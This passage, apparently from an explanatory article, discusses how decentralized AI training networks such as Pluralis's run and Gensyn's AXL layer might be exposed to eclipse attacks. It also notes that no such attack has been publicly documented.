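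Admitted nodes found one another through a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the nodes. Any admitted node could write to it, so an attacker who got past the Authorizer might have been able to use it to hide other nodes from a victim.

Feeding the victim a false average would have been harder, because only Pluralis's own nodes did the averaging. A node that failed two of its last three averaging rounds also shut itself down, so one that lost contact would soon have stopped training. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes, although they aim for a protocol without central orchestration.

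The company Gensyn offers a peer-to-peer layer called AXL that moves data between machines without a central server. A training run's exposure to eclipse attacks on such a layer would depend on how nodes got their first peers' addresses and who could create identities.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an eclipse attack on any of these training networks. This is only weak evidence that they could withstand one, because central screening, averaging or validation has so far given attackers little opportunity to try.
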